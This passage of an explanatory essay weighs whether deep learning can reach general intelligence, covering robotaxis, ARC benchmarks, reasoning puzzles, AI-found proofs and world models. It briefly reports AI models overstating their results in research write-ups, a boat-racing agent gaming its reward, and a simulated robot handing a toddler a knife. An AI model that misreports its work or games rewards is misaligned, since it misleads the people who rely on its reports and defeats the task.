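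| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | A test version of city driving for a small group of owners, who had to supervise it |
| January 2022 | Driving more safely than a person that year | The test version for any North American buyer of the option, still supervised |
| October 2024 | Unsupervised driving in Texas and California in 2025 | A small taxi service in Austin and the San Francisco area, with an employee in each car |
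| July 2025 | Robotaxis for about half the US population by the end of 2025 | The same two areas |

In January 2026 Tesla began carrying some passengers in Austin without an employee in the car. The software it sold to private owners at that time, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), still required a driver to watch the road and be ready to take over.

The product improved between these dates, from following a motorway lane in 2017 to completing many city trips without help in 2025. It must often have looked nearly finished to a supervising driver, as the argument from rare events predicts. Tesla's early demonstrations also overstated what the cars could do. A video it published in 2016 opened with the statement that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Ashok Elluswamy, a senior Tesla engineer, testified in 2022 that the car had followed a route the team had mapped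 in advance, and that drivers had intervened during test runs.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses car makers and dealers in the state, accused Tesla in July 2022 of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Tesla pointed to its warnings that drivers must stay attentive. An administrative judge found the marketing deceptive and proposed suspending Tesla's licences for 30 days. In December 2025 the department adopted the finding but gave Tesla time to change its wording before any suspension of sales. In February 2026 it announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would not be suspended. The case was about what the names led buyers to believe, so it doesn't show how well the cars drive.

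Owners have also sued Tesla over the missed dates. In 2022 the company's lawyers argued that failing to reach a "long-term, aspirational goal" is not fraud. If the dates were only aspirations, they were useless as forecasts. A federal judge allowed California buyers to proceed as a class in August 2025. In a separate case that month, a Miami jury held Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in which the driver, using Autopilot, had reached for a dropped phone, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million.

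### Waymo's record

Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. By the end of February 2026 it was carrying passengers in ten American metropolitan areas, including San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and Miami. Its cars have since passed 200 million miles, according to Transformer.

Waymo compared 127 million of those miles, driven up to September 2025, with the record of human drivers in the same cities. Its cars had about 90% fewer crashes that caused serious injury and about 80% fewer that caused any injury. The comparison is Waymo's own and depends on an estimate of how many human crashes go unreported. But an earlier study with the insurer Swiss Re, which used liability claims over 25 million miles, found a similar difference, with 92% fewer injury claims. Both studies cover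 only the places and conditions in which Waymo chooses to drive. They are strong evidence about injuries there but weak on deaths, because human drivers would be expected to cause only two or three deaths in 200 million miles.

In unclear situations, a car can also request help from a remote worker, who might confirm that a lane is closed or suggest a way round an obstacle while the software keeps driving. In February 2026 Waymo said that it had about 70 such workers on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That would be too few if the cars needed constant guidance. In terms of LeCun's formula, the workers prevent some of the errors that the software would otherwise make.

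This safeguard works best when cars run into trouble at different times. On December 20, 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm. So many asked at once that the answers were delayed, and cars stood still at intersections and blocked traffic. Waymo suspended the service. That month it also recalled its whole fleet's software because cars in Austin had repeatedly passed school buses stopped to let children on or off. School buses are common, but encounters with a stopped bus with its warning lights on make up a tiny part of all driving. Transformer noted that even at 200 million miles, a Waymo might still drive in circles for no apparent reason.

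### Scaling, sensors or a smaller task

Waymo's success shows that rare events are not a permanent barrier to deep learning. Its cars rely mainly on neural networks to recognize objects, predict what other road users will do and plan a path. In 2025 Mustafa Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo trained models of different sizes on about 500,000 hours of driving and found that errors in prediction and planning fell as computation increased, much as the loss of language models does.

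However, scaling can't be the whole explanation, because Tesla had more of the main input, driving data. By early 2026 its customers had driven about seven billion miles with the supervised software, dozens of times Waymo's driverless total. That January, Musk wrote that safe unsupervised driving would need about ten billion miles of data, because of reality's "long tail" of complexity. Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo also uses radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Waymo also maps each city in detail before it starts a service there.

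Extra sensors and maps supply information that cameras miss. In fog or against a low sun, a camera may not capture enough to locate a pedestrian. Lidar can locate the pedestrian against the sun, though perhaps not in fog. Adding sensors and maps was an alternative to collecting more camera footage, and it did not require a new kind of learning system.

Limits on where the cars go, by contrast, change the task. A company that chooses its streets and suspends the service in bad weather avoids many rare events, and it can learn the oddities of one city at a time. Such limits probably mattered most at the start, when Waymo's driverless service covered only some quiet, sunny suburbs. They explain less of its later record, since the same basic system now handles dense city centres and motorways. No published experiment separates the effects of sensors, maps, service limits and larger networks,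 so nobody can say how much each contributed.

The history of driverless cars partly supports the claim that a little more progress will suffice. A deep learning system reached a level of reliability that many people doubted it could reach. But Waymo's project took more than a decade to launch a public driverless service, and the service was for a smaller task than the one Musk had promised, which was to drive any owner's car almost anywhere. Critics who predicted that driverless cars would need a fundamentally different kind of AI were wrong about selected cities, but they could still be right about unrestricted driving. Tesla's approach is a cleaner test of that, provided that it uses only cameras and no detailed local maps. If its cars come to drive unsupervised wherever their owners want to go, with fewer serious crashes than human drivers have, then more data and larger networks will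 have been enough.

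## Problems unlike anything in the training data

Driverless cars can cope with many rare events because those events resemble common ones. Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks fail at something harder: problems so unlike their training examples that no similar case helps. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, gave a full version of the argument, which has three premises:

1. Neural networks do well on cases close to their training examples and badly on cases far from them.
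2. Some important tasks require applying a rule to cases far from every example.
3. More data never covers every case, because the world keeps producing new ones.

Gary Marcus concluded that deep learning will not lead to AGI unless developers combine it with other techniques. *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, his 2022 essay in Nautilus, names symbol manipulation as the most important of these. An example of symbol manipulation is applying a rule of algebra such as x = y + 2, which works for every value of y, including values nobody has tried.

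### Copying even numbers

Marcus's clearest evidence is an experiment from 1997. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers as examples. The networks then copied some even numbers they had never seen, but they failed on every odd number. Given 15, for example, a network gave 14. Adding units and layers didn't help.

In binary, 14 is 1110 and 15 is 1111. Every even number ends in 0, so the input unit for the last digit was off in every training example. Training changes a weight in proportion to the input that passes through it, so the weights leading from that unit never changed. The output unit for the last digit only had to produce 0, and it learned to do so regardless of the input.

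The examples fit two rules equally well: "copy the number" and "copy all the digits except the last, and write 0 there". People choose the first because they have copied many other things. A large language model has a similar advantage because its training text is full of repeated names, numbers and lines of code. A number it has never seen is therefore closer to its training data than 15 was to the training data of Marcus's networks. Marcus notes that training his networks on odd numbers in a different context made no difference, but they had at most three layers and had learned almost nothing else. How far a problem is from the training data depends on what else the network has learned, and the premises include no way to measure that distance.

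### The failures Marcus named

Marcus wrote in 2018 that deep learning had no way to learn an abstract idea from a verbal definition. His example was the invented word "schmister", a sister between the ages of 10 and 21. Two years later, OpenAI showed that GPT-3 could use invented words in sensible sentences after seeing them defined once. Marcus also listed common-sense questions that he thought were outside deep learning's scope, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. In 2022 he described giving GPT-3 a story in which someone adds a spoonful of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued it by having the person drink the mixture and die. Today's leading models handle all these examples easily.

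Other weaknesses on his list remain. Models invent answers, developers can't fully explain how a network reaches an answer, and initial training takes far more text than a person could read.

The successes are also weaker evidence than they look. Once a critic publishes a question, the question and its answer can end up in the next model's training data. A fair test needs new problems that the developers have never seen.

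Marcus's 2022 essay included one such test, the 1987 computer game NetHack. The player explores a dungeon, and the game generates a new one each time, so memorizing the map is useless. In a 2021 competition, a program made entirely of hand-written rules beat the best deep learning entry by a score of three to one.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, proposed a more general test in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. If two chess programs play equally well, but one learned from 100 games and the other from 10 million, the one that learned from 100 games is more intelligent by his definition.

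In simplified form, each task a system masters contributes

difficulty of generalizing / (built-in knowledge + experience)

to its intelligence. The difficulty is high when the task differs greatly from what the system has practised. Chollet defined all three quantities by the lengths of the shortest computer programs that would do certain jobs. Nobody can calculate such lengths in general, so he also created a practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC).

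An ARC puzzle consists of coloured grids of at most 30 by 30 cells. According to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), each puzzle typically has two to six demonstrations of a hidden rule, and the solver must apply that rule to a new grid. Here is an invented miniature, with digits for colours and dots for empty cells:

```
Demonstration 1        Demonstration 2        Test
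. 3 3 . 5   . 3 3 . .   7 . . 4 4   . . . 4 4   6 6 . . 3
. 3 3 . . → . 3 3 . .   . . . . 4 → . . . . 4   6 . . . . → ?
2 . . . .   . . . . .   . 3 3 . .   . . . . .   6 . 8 8 .
```

The first demonstration fits the rule "keep colour 3", but the second does not, because the 3s disappear. The rule "keep the largest shape" fits both, so the test answer is the grid with only the 6s. The next puzzle would have a different rule.

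### How three versions of ARC fell

The first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, use such grids. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of simple games without instructions. A player must experiment to learn what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Chollet (2026) reported that, at the benchmark's release, people could solve every game, while the leading AI systems scored below 1%.

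The table's earlier figures come from the foundation that runs the tests, in ARC Prize (2025), *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The later results come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* and *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The two competition winners ran offline on a separate set of hidden puzzles, so their scores are not strictly comparable with the others.

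| Version | Date | System | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | – |
| 1 | December 2024 | Early version of OpenAI's o3 | 87.5% | Thousands of dollars a puzzle (estimate) |
| 1 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | – |
| 2 | 2025 | NVARC, competition winner | 24.0% | $0.20 a puzzle |
| 2 | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 a puzzle |
| 2 | December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's scaffold | 54% | $30 a puzzle |
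| 2 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | – |
| 2 | December 2026 | Fields Model, competition winner | 91.25% | – |
| 3 | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | About $10,000 in total |
| 3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| 3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard scaffold | 62.7% | $26,098 in total |
| 3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's memory features | 99.9% | $18,817 in total |
| 3 | December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, standard scaffold | 81.2% | – |
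| 3 | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's memory features | 100% | – |

The human figure of 100% means that every task could be solved by some untrained people, but individuals averaged about 64% on one set of version 1 puzzles and about 60% on version 2. On version 3, ARC Prize compares the number of moves a system needs on each level with the median for the people who completed it. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median on 96% of levels, but it was much more expensive. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed, so for the cost of Astra's best run, it could have paid people to play over a thousand games.

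The gap between Astra's two scores comes from memory. The standard scaffold passes on only the notes the model writes down, while OpenAI's own features also preserve its hidden reasoning between moves. OpenAI had found in July that two such settings tripled an earlier model's score (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Some early failures on ARC-AGI-3 therefore came from a lack of memory rather than an inability to generalize.

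Others were what Marcus would have predicted. ARC Prize studied 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found that both models repeatedly mistook the new games for old ones such as Tetris, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5 treated one game about combining keys as Breakout and looked for a ball.

GPT-6 Astra did far better four months later, partly by writing the rules of each game in a compact notation much like algebra. This supports Marcus's view that symbols help with unfamiliar problems. But he expected that designers would have to add the symbols, whereas Astra created its own while playing.

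### Whether the puzzles are still unfamiliar

The games in the official ARC-AGI-3 test are hidden, so developers can't train on the answers, but they can train on similar games. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the test's format had become public, and The Decoder suggests that practice on similar puzzles may explain part of the model's lead. The evidence comes from Witness, a private set of puzzle games built by Guanghan Ning. On Witness, Opus 5 only tied with two other models, and its improvement over the older Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unusual way.

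That is evidence that familiarity still matters, although it comes from one small test and predates GPT-6 Astra. Familiarity also helps on the grid puzzles. Cognizant trained a transformer with only 75 million parameters on ARC data alone, in about four hours on a single chip, and it solved 76% of a public set of version 1 puzzles. A network can therefore score well on these puzzles without being generally intelligent. The same network solved only 17% of version 2, so even a small change in the puzzles lowered its score sharply. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a similar concern, that the whole series may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

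High scores also don't show how intelligent the systems are by Chollet's own definition. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in cost. The definition also takes into account everything a system learned beforehand, and Astra had far more training than any of the human players. But ARC does show that deep learning systems can work out the rules of a game they have never seen, which they almost never could in March 2026. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress but not AGI, because the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals.

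### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, a team at Apple tested reasoning in a different way, by making the same puzzle steadily longer. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
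- **Checker Jumping:** swap a row of red pieces with a row of blue ones by sliding and jumping.
- **River Crossing:** take pairs of actors and agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there.
- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared models that write a long chain of thought with versions of the same models that don't. On easy puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well or better. On puzzles of medium length, the chain of thought helped. Beyond a certain length, both kinds scored zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but began to fail at eight discs, which takes 255.

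Two further results seemed to point to a deeper problem than length. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the models failed, the models wrote shorter chains of thought, though they were well short of their length limit. And when Shojaee and colleagues put a complete method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same point.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days that the experiment was at fault. Models had a limit of 64,000 tokens, and each move takes about 10, so they had room for the 4,095 moves of a 12-disc puzzle but not for the 8,191 of a 13-disc puzzle. Lawsen also pointed out that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so the experiment had marked models wrong for not solving puzzles that have no solution. When Lawsen instead asked several models for a program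 that prints the moves for 15 discs, they nearly always wrote a correct one.

The mistake about River Crossing was real, but neither it nor the token limit explains the main result. Models failed River Crossing even with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. The Tower of Hanoi with eight discs needs only about 2,550 tokens, a small fraction of the limit. Lawsen acknowledges that the failures came well before the limit and suggests that the models chose to stop, quoting one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". This may explain some failures, but not those where a model made an illegal move early on. The test in which models wrote a program instead of listing the moves was very small, and it measured something different. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming textbooks, so the program is close to the training data even when the list of moves is not.

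Marcus dismissed the replies in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* and described Lawsen's as an error-ridden joke written by AI. Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing and corrected several mistakes. Marcus also pointed to an experiment at Tufts University with networks that control robots. The best network solved a three-block version of the Tower of Hanoi in 34% of attempts, and none solved a four-block version. A hybrid with a symbolic planner solved the three-block version in 95% of attempts and the four-block version in 78%, but Marcus says its designers built it for this particular task.

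The Apple study's strongest support for his argument is the contrast between two puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that long River Crossing solutions are rare on the web. They couldn't check this, and River Crossing also offers more choices at each step, which could explain the difference. They also didn't test people, many of whom would make a mistake somewhere in 255 moves without pen and paper. The study shows that the models of early 2025 were unreliable at carrying out long procedures without running code, but not that this weakness is permanent. A model that can write and run a program can largely avoid it.

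### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics is a harder test of Marcus's argument, because mathematicians spend most of their time applying rules to new cases. Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark consists of original problems, and its hardest tier is research-level. When that tier launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. The Chinese technology site QbitAI reported that in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

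The people who wrote those problems knew the answers. AI systems then proved three results that nobody had been able to prove.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long asked whether a smooth flow could develop infinite speeds, or "blow up". On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. Mathematicians coordinated the process but did not shape the content, according to Port's *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*. The computation cost at least about $15 million, according to Aaronson's *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026). People dispute who deserves credit but agree that the work built on an approach by two human mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

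In October, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is NP-hard. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction.

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the pattern of the prime numbers. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with Claude. He chose the overall strategy, and Claude supplied several crucial later steps, some of which used mathematics he had not mastered. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the formal version has about 17 million lines and that proof-checking programs certified it within a day.

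Some tasks do require rules that work far from any example, and finding these proofs was one of them, since no training text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But neural networks did much or all of the work, so the existence of such tasks no longer shows that networks will fail at them.

A defender of the argument could fairly say that the proofs were not far from the training data, since every line of a formal proof applies a familiar rule and the Navier–Stokes proof extended a known approach. But this greatly weakens the argument's conclusion. If familiar steps can lead to a theorem that had defeated mathematicians for 160 years, a system can reach results very far from its examples without straying far from them at any single step.

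More data still never covers every case, but the proofs show why this matters less than Marcus thought. OpenAI's agents did the equivalent of about a century of continuous work by one agent, and in the process produced material that no training set contained. They could try an idea, see it fail and try another. Training had to give them a good sense of which ideas to try, but it didn't have to include an example of the answer.

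### Whether automatic checking marks the boundary

In October 2026, Marcus replied that this kind of success may be confined to domains with automatic checking. A proof checker helps twice. During training it can reward correct proofs, and afterwards it can pick the one correct proof out of thousands of attempts. If a system has a 0.1% chance of finding a proof on each independent attempt, it has a 99% chance of finding at least one in 5,000 attempts. With a checker, that system has solved the problem. Without one, somebody has to find a few correct proofs among thousands of wrong ones. (A later question is whether a model with a proof checker still counts as deep learning.)

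The reply is plausible, but it differs from the original argument. In 2018 Marcus placed the limit of deep learning between familiar and unfamiliar problems. The new limit is between problems with and without automatic checks, and some of the problems now considered within reach are extremely unfamiliar.

Even in mathematics, a proof checker can establish that a theorem is true but not that a paper explains why. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge compared OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes paper with the computer-checked version and found that they don't match. Hansen thinks the checked version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

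AI research offers a more direct test of Marcus's reply. In October 2026, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their results don't show whether they could have invented it.

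This failure fits Marcus's reply less well than it seems to. The agents had an automatic check, because a program can measure how good a training method is by training a model with it and testing the result. But each check took time and money, so the agents could try far fewer ideas than an agent with a proof checker. The overstated write-ups fit better, because no program stopped the models from drawing conclusions that their data didn't support. The experiment suggests that how much time and money a check takes matters, as well as whether one exists. The two models may also simply have been poor at inventing methods, and a single task can't distinguish these explanations.

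Kirgis and colleagues' *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) tested agents on two whole research projects, using questions that human researchers had already answered in unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both of the resulting papers. Marcus would expect this, since a program can check whether code runs but not whether a study answers its question. However, two projects are a very small sample, and researchers who have already answered a question may be reluctant to accept a different answer.

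The TASTE test, which Baig, Joren and Benton published in August 2026, isolates judgement. It contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and a model has to pick the one in each pair that experts preferred. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on the model's score is about 10 points either way, so the model may have done little better than guessing, but it probably did worse than people. In a rerun that November, two newer models scored close to 50% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below 50%.

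TASTE is the best evidence for Marcus's reply. The models in the rerun came from the same months as the great proofs, yet they judged proposals no better than the summer's models did. The test is narrow, and since people reach only 77%, the experts' preferences are partly a matter of opinion. Developers have also had few automatic rewards for training this kind of judgement, so the test doesn't settle whether it is out of reach or models have just had less training in it.

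ARC Prize is preparing a fourth version of its test for early 2027, which will require models to come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture already suggests that models can invent things. If a program can score the test's answers, a high score would show that they can, but not that they can recognize a good idea when no program can score it.

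## Learning from little experience and acting in the physical world

In November 2026, the month of the Riemann proof, nine leading language models made a total of 90 attempts to load a simulated dishwasher and got five dishes into the rack. Critics give three explanations for such failures, all based on how these models learn. Yann LeCun says that text contains too little information about the physical world, and that a system should predict abstract states of the world instead of words or pixels. Rich Sutton and David Silver say that intelligence comes from acting and learning from the consequences, which a model with fixed weights doesn't do. Other critics point out that machines need far more experience than people do. Answering one of these arguments doesn't necessarily answer the others. For example, a system that learned only from video would meet LeCun's objection to text but would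 still learn nothing from its own actions.

### What text leaves out

In a debate with Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, LeCun compared a language model with a four-year-old child. By his figures, which The Decoder reported, a model trains on about 30 trillion words, which would take a person half a million years to read. The child has read almost nothing, but its eyes have sent about 10¹⁴ bytes to its brain, roughly as much data as the model's training text. In its first months, the child learned that dropped things fall and that hidden things still exist.

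At the quoted rate of 20 megabytes a second, the child would take in about 10¹⁵ bytes over four years of waking hours, ten times LeCun's total. More seriously, bytes are a poor measure of useful information. Two video frames a fraction of a second apart are almost identical, while a page about bridges may condense years of observation. People born blind also learn that things fall and persist, so this knowledge doesn't depend on large amounts of visual data.

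LeCun has a stronger case when he says that text omits much of what a body needs to know, such as how hard to squeeze a wet glass. In *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI* (O'Brien, 2026), Martial Hebert, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, says that picking up a coffee mug involves the shape of the surroundings, the motion of the hand and its contact with the cup. Brown replied to LeCun that a simple training goal can produce complex abilities, as evolution did, and pointed to Olympiad problems that models solved without having seen them. But everything needed to solve an Olympiad problem can be written down, so this example doesn't answer LeCun's point about what text omits. A better answer is that the leading models now also train on images.

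### Predicting states instead of pixels

LeCun's second objection concerns what a system predicts. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because its vocabulary is limited, but there are far too many possible video frames to list. Even a 100-by-100-pixel picture in 256 shades of grey has about 10²⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. Most of the differences between them, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree in the wind, don't matter, and nobody could predict them anyway.

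His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an input inside a network. In the video version, training works like this:

1. The training program hides part of a video clip.
2. A network called an encoder turns the visible part into an embedding.
3. A second encoder sees the whole clip and produces an embedding of the hidden part.
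4. A third network, the predictor, estimates that embedding from the visible part and the location of the gap.
5. Training adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to make the estimate more accurate.

The system doesn't have to redraw the missing pixels. If a ball rolls behind a box, an embedding that contains the ball's position and speed helps to predict where it will come out, and the embedding can omit the carpet's pattern. Training could also make the predictions perfect by having both encoders give the same numbers for every clip, but the embeddings would then be useless. To prevent this, training doesn't adjust the second encoder's weights directly. Instead, they slowly follow those of the first.

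A robot also has to predict what its own movements will do. In 2025 Mahmoud Assran and colleagues at Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video. They then trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of robot arms, including the commands that moved them. To give the robot a task, they showed it a photograph of the desired result. If z is the embedding of what the camera sees now, g the embedding of the photograph and P(z, a) the predicted embedding after a series of movements a, the program searches for the movements that make the distance

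|P(z, a) − g|

as small as possible. The robot makes the first movement, looks again and repeats the search.

The team tested this on robot arms in two laboratories that were not in the training recordings. Without further training, the arms picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and a box in 65%. A rival system from Nvidia that predicts video images did much worse, and took about four minutes to plan each movement, compared with 16 seconds for the team's system. This is good evidence that a robot can learn a lot from watching and then needs little practice. But the tasks were short, the researchers supplied photographs of the intermediate stages, and they tried several camera positions before finding one that worked. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that current models of this type are still brittle, according to preprints from LeCun's own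 circle in May 2026.

A system can predict both states and images. WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026) describes a system from Abu Dhabi that predicts how an internal representation will change and then turns the result back into video, so that people can compare the prediction with what happens.

### World models inside next-word predictors

LeCun is trying to build a world model, which he defines as something that lets an agent predict the consequences of its own actions. Kahn reported that LeCun said at Davos he could not imagine building agents without one. Language models might form world models anyway, because knowing what a text describes helps predict the next word.

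In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues tested whether a small transformer trained only on lists of moves would form a representation of the board in Othello, a game in which players place discs on 64 squares and flip the opposing discs they enclose. The transformer was never shown the board or the rules, but it learned to continue games with almost exclusively legal moves. The researchers then trained probes, small separate networks that predict the colour of each square from the transformer's internal numbers. The best probes got about 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about a quarter when the transformer was untrained. When the researchers changed the internal numbers to flip a disc, the transformer switched to moves that were legal on the altered board, which showed that it had formed a representation of the board and was using it.

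Keyon Vafa and colleagues got a less encouraging result in 2024 when they trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in New York. Nearly every turn the networks produced was legal. Two routes to the same junction should allow the same onward journeys, but the networks often treated the routes differently. The map implied by their answers contained streets that don't exist, some running over other streets. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%.

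A network trained on random walks handled detours far better than one trained on sensible taxi routes, although both only predicted the next turn. Sensible routes contain few wrong turns, so a network trained on them seldom sees how to recover from one. The difference suggests that much of the problem came from the training examples rather than from next-token prediction itself.

Vafa's group found a similar gap in 2025 in a transformer trained to predict simulated planetary orbits. Its predictions were very accurate, but when the researchers trained it further to output the forces on the planets, the forces didn't follow Newton's law of gravity. Accurate predictions are therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the underlying rules.

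By 2026, models could also build a world model while working. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra wrote rules for itself in ARC-AGI-3 and used them to plan its moves, so the rules fit LeCun's definition. Homes and offices are harder than such small games. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then as the controllers of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written versions. When controlling the robot, they often misread their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, but the contrast supports LeCun, because a model can know that toddlers shouldn't have knives and still fail to recognize the situation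 in front of it.

### Learning from consequences

Sutton and Silver contrast animals, which learn what happens next, with models that imitate text, which learn what a person would say next. In their 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they call for agents that act over long periods, get their rewards from the world instead of from human judges, and keep learning throughout.

Sutton and Andrew Barto worked out one way to do this in the 1980s, called temporal-difference learning. Suppose a commuter expects a 30-minute drive. After 10 minutes she reaches a jammed bridge and expects to need another 30, so her new estimate for the whole trip is 40. The method moves the old estimate part of the way towards the new one:

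new estimate = 30 + 0.1 × (10 + 30 − 30) = 31

The factor 0.1 is the learning rate. She learns something before she arrives, without needing to be told the right answer. According to Transformer, scientists later realized that the brain's dopamine system uses the same algorithm.

Silver's AlphaZero became very strong at chess without human examples, but chess suits this kind of learning unusually well because a computer can play millions of games against itself and the rules determine who won. In an open-ended job, it is often unclear which action deserves a reward, and a badly chosen reward teaches the wrong thing. In an early OpenAI experiment, agents rewarded for hitting targets in a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

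Language models already learn from some consequences, through reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks. But Sutton and Silver are still right that this learning normally stops before release. If a gardener follows a model's advice and frost kills her tomatoes, she will plant later the following year, but her loss won't change the model's weights.

### Why developers freeze the weights

One reason is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Suppose a network that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has learned to give 2 for the input (1, 1), with both weights at 1. Developers then train it to give 3 for the input (1, 0). Because x₂ is 0, training changes only w₁, which rises to 3, and the network now gives 4 for the first input. Weights of 3 and −1 would give both answers correctly, and training that alternated between the two examples would reach them.

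Developers of large models can do the same by mixing old material into new training, but every update then requires more computation. Another approach is to limit which weights change. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a small language model new facts and then retested it on general questions. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary training, by 71% with a common method that trains only a small set of added weights, and by 11% when they changed only the few memory entries most relevant to the new facts. Researchers can therefore reduce forgetting without abandoning neural networks, though teaching isolated facts to a small model falls far short of building an agent that learns on the job for years.

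Safety is another reason to keep a model fixed after release. A company can test a fixed model beforehand, but it can't test everything that a changing one might learn. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of launch, after users had taught it to post abuse.

Current systems mostly make up for fixed weights with notes and programs. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which each model practised a task five times and kept only the files it had written. It then faced ten new scenes, starting each with a copy of those files. Better software can bring large gains. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a Robocurve experiment in which GPT-6.2 Astra controlled real robot arms that had to stand three bottles upright. With new control tools, which OpenAI's coding agent helped to develop, the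 same model's successes rose from 5 in 10 to 10 in 10, its median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and its average cost fell from $164 to $13.

Notes work well for facts and procedures, and programs can store some physical skills, but both work less well for anything a worker learns by feel. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) points out that people learn easily on the job and that nobody has yet given robots the same ability.

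### Counting experience fairly

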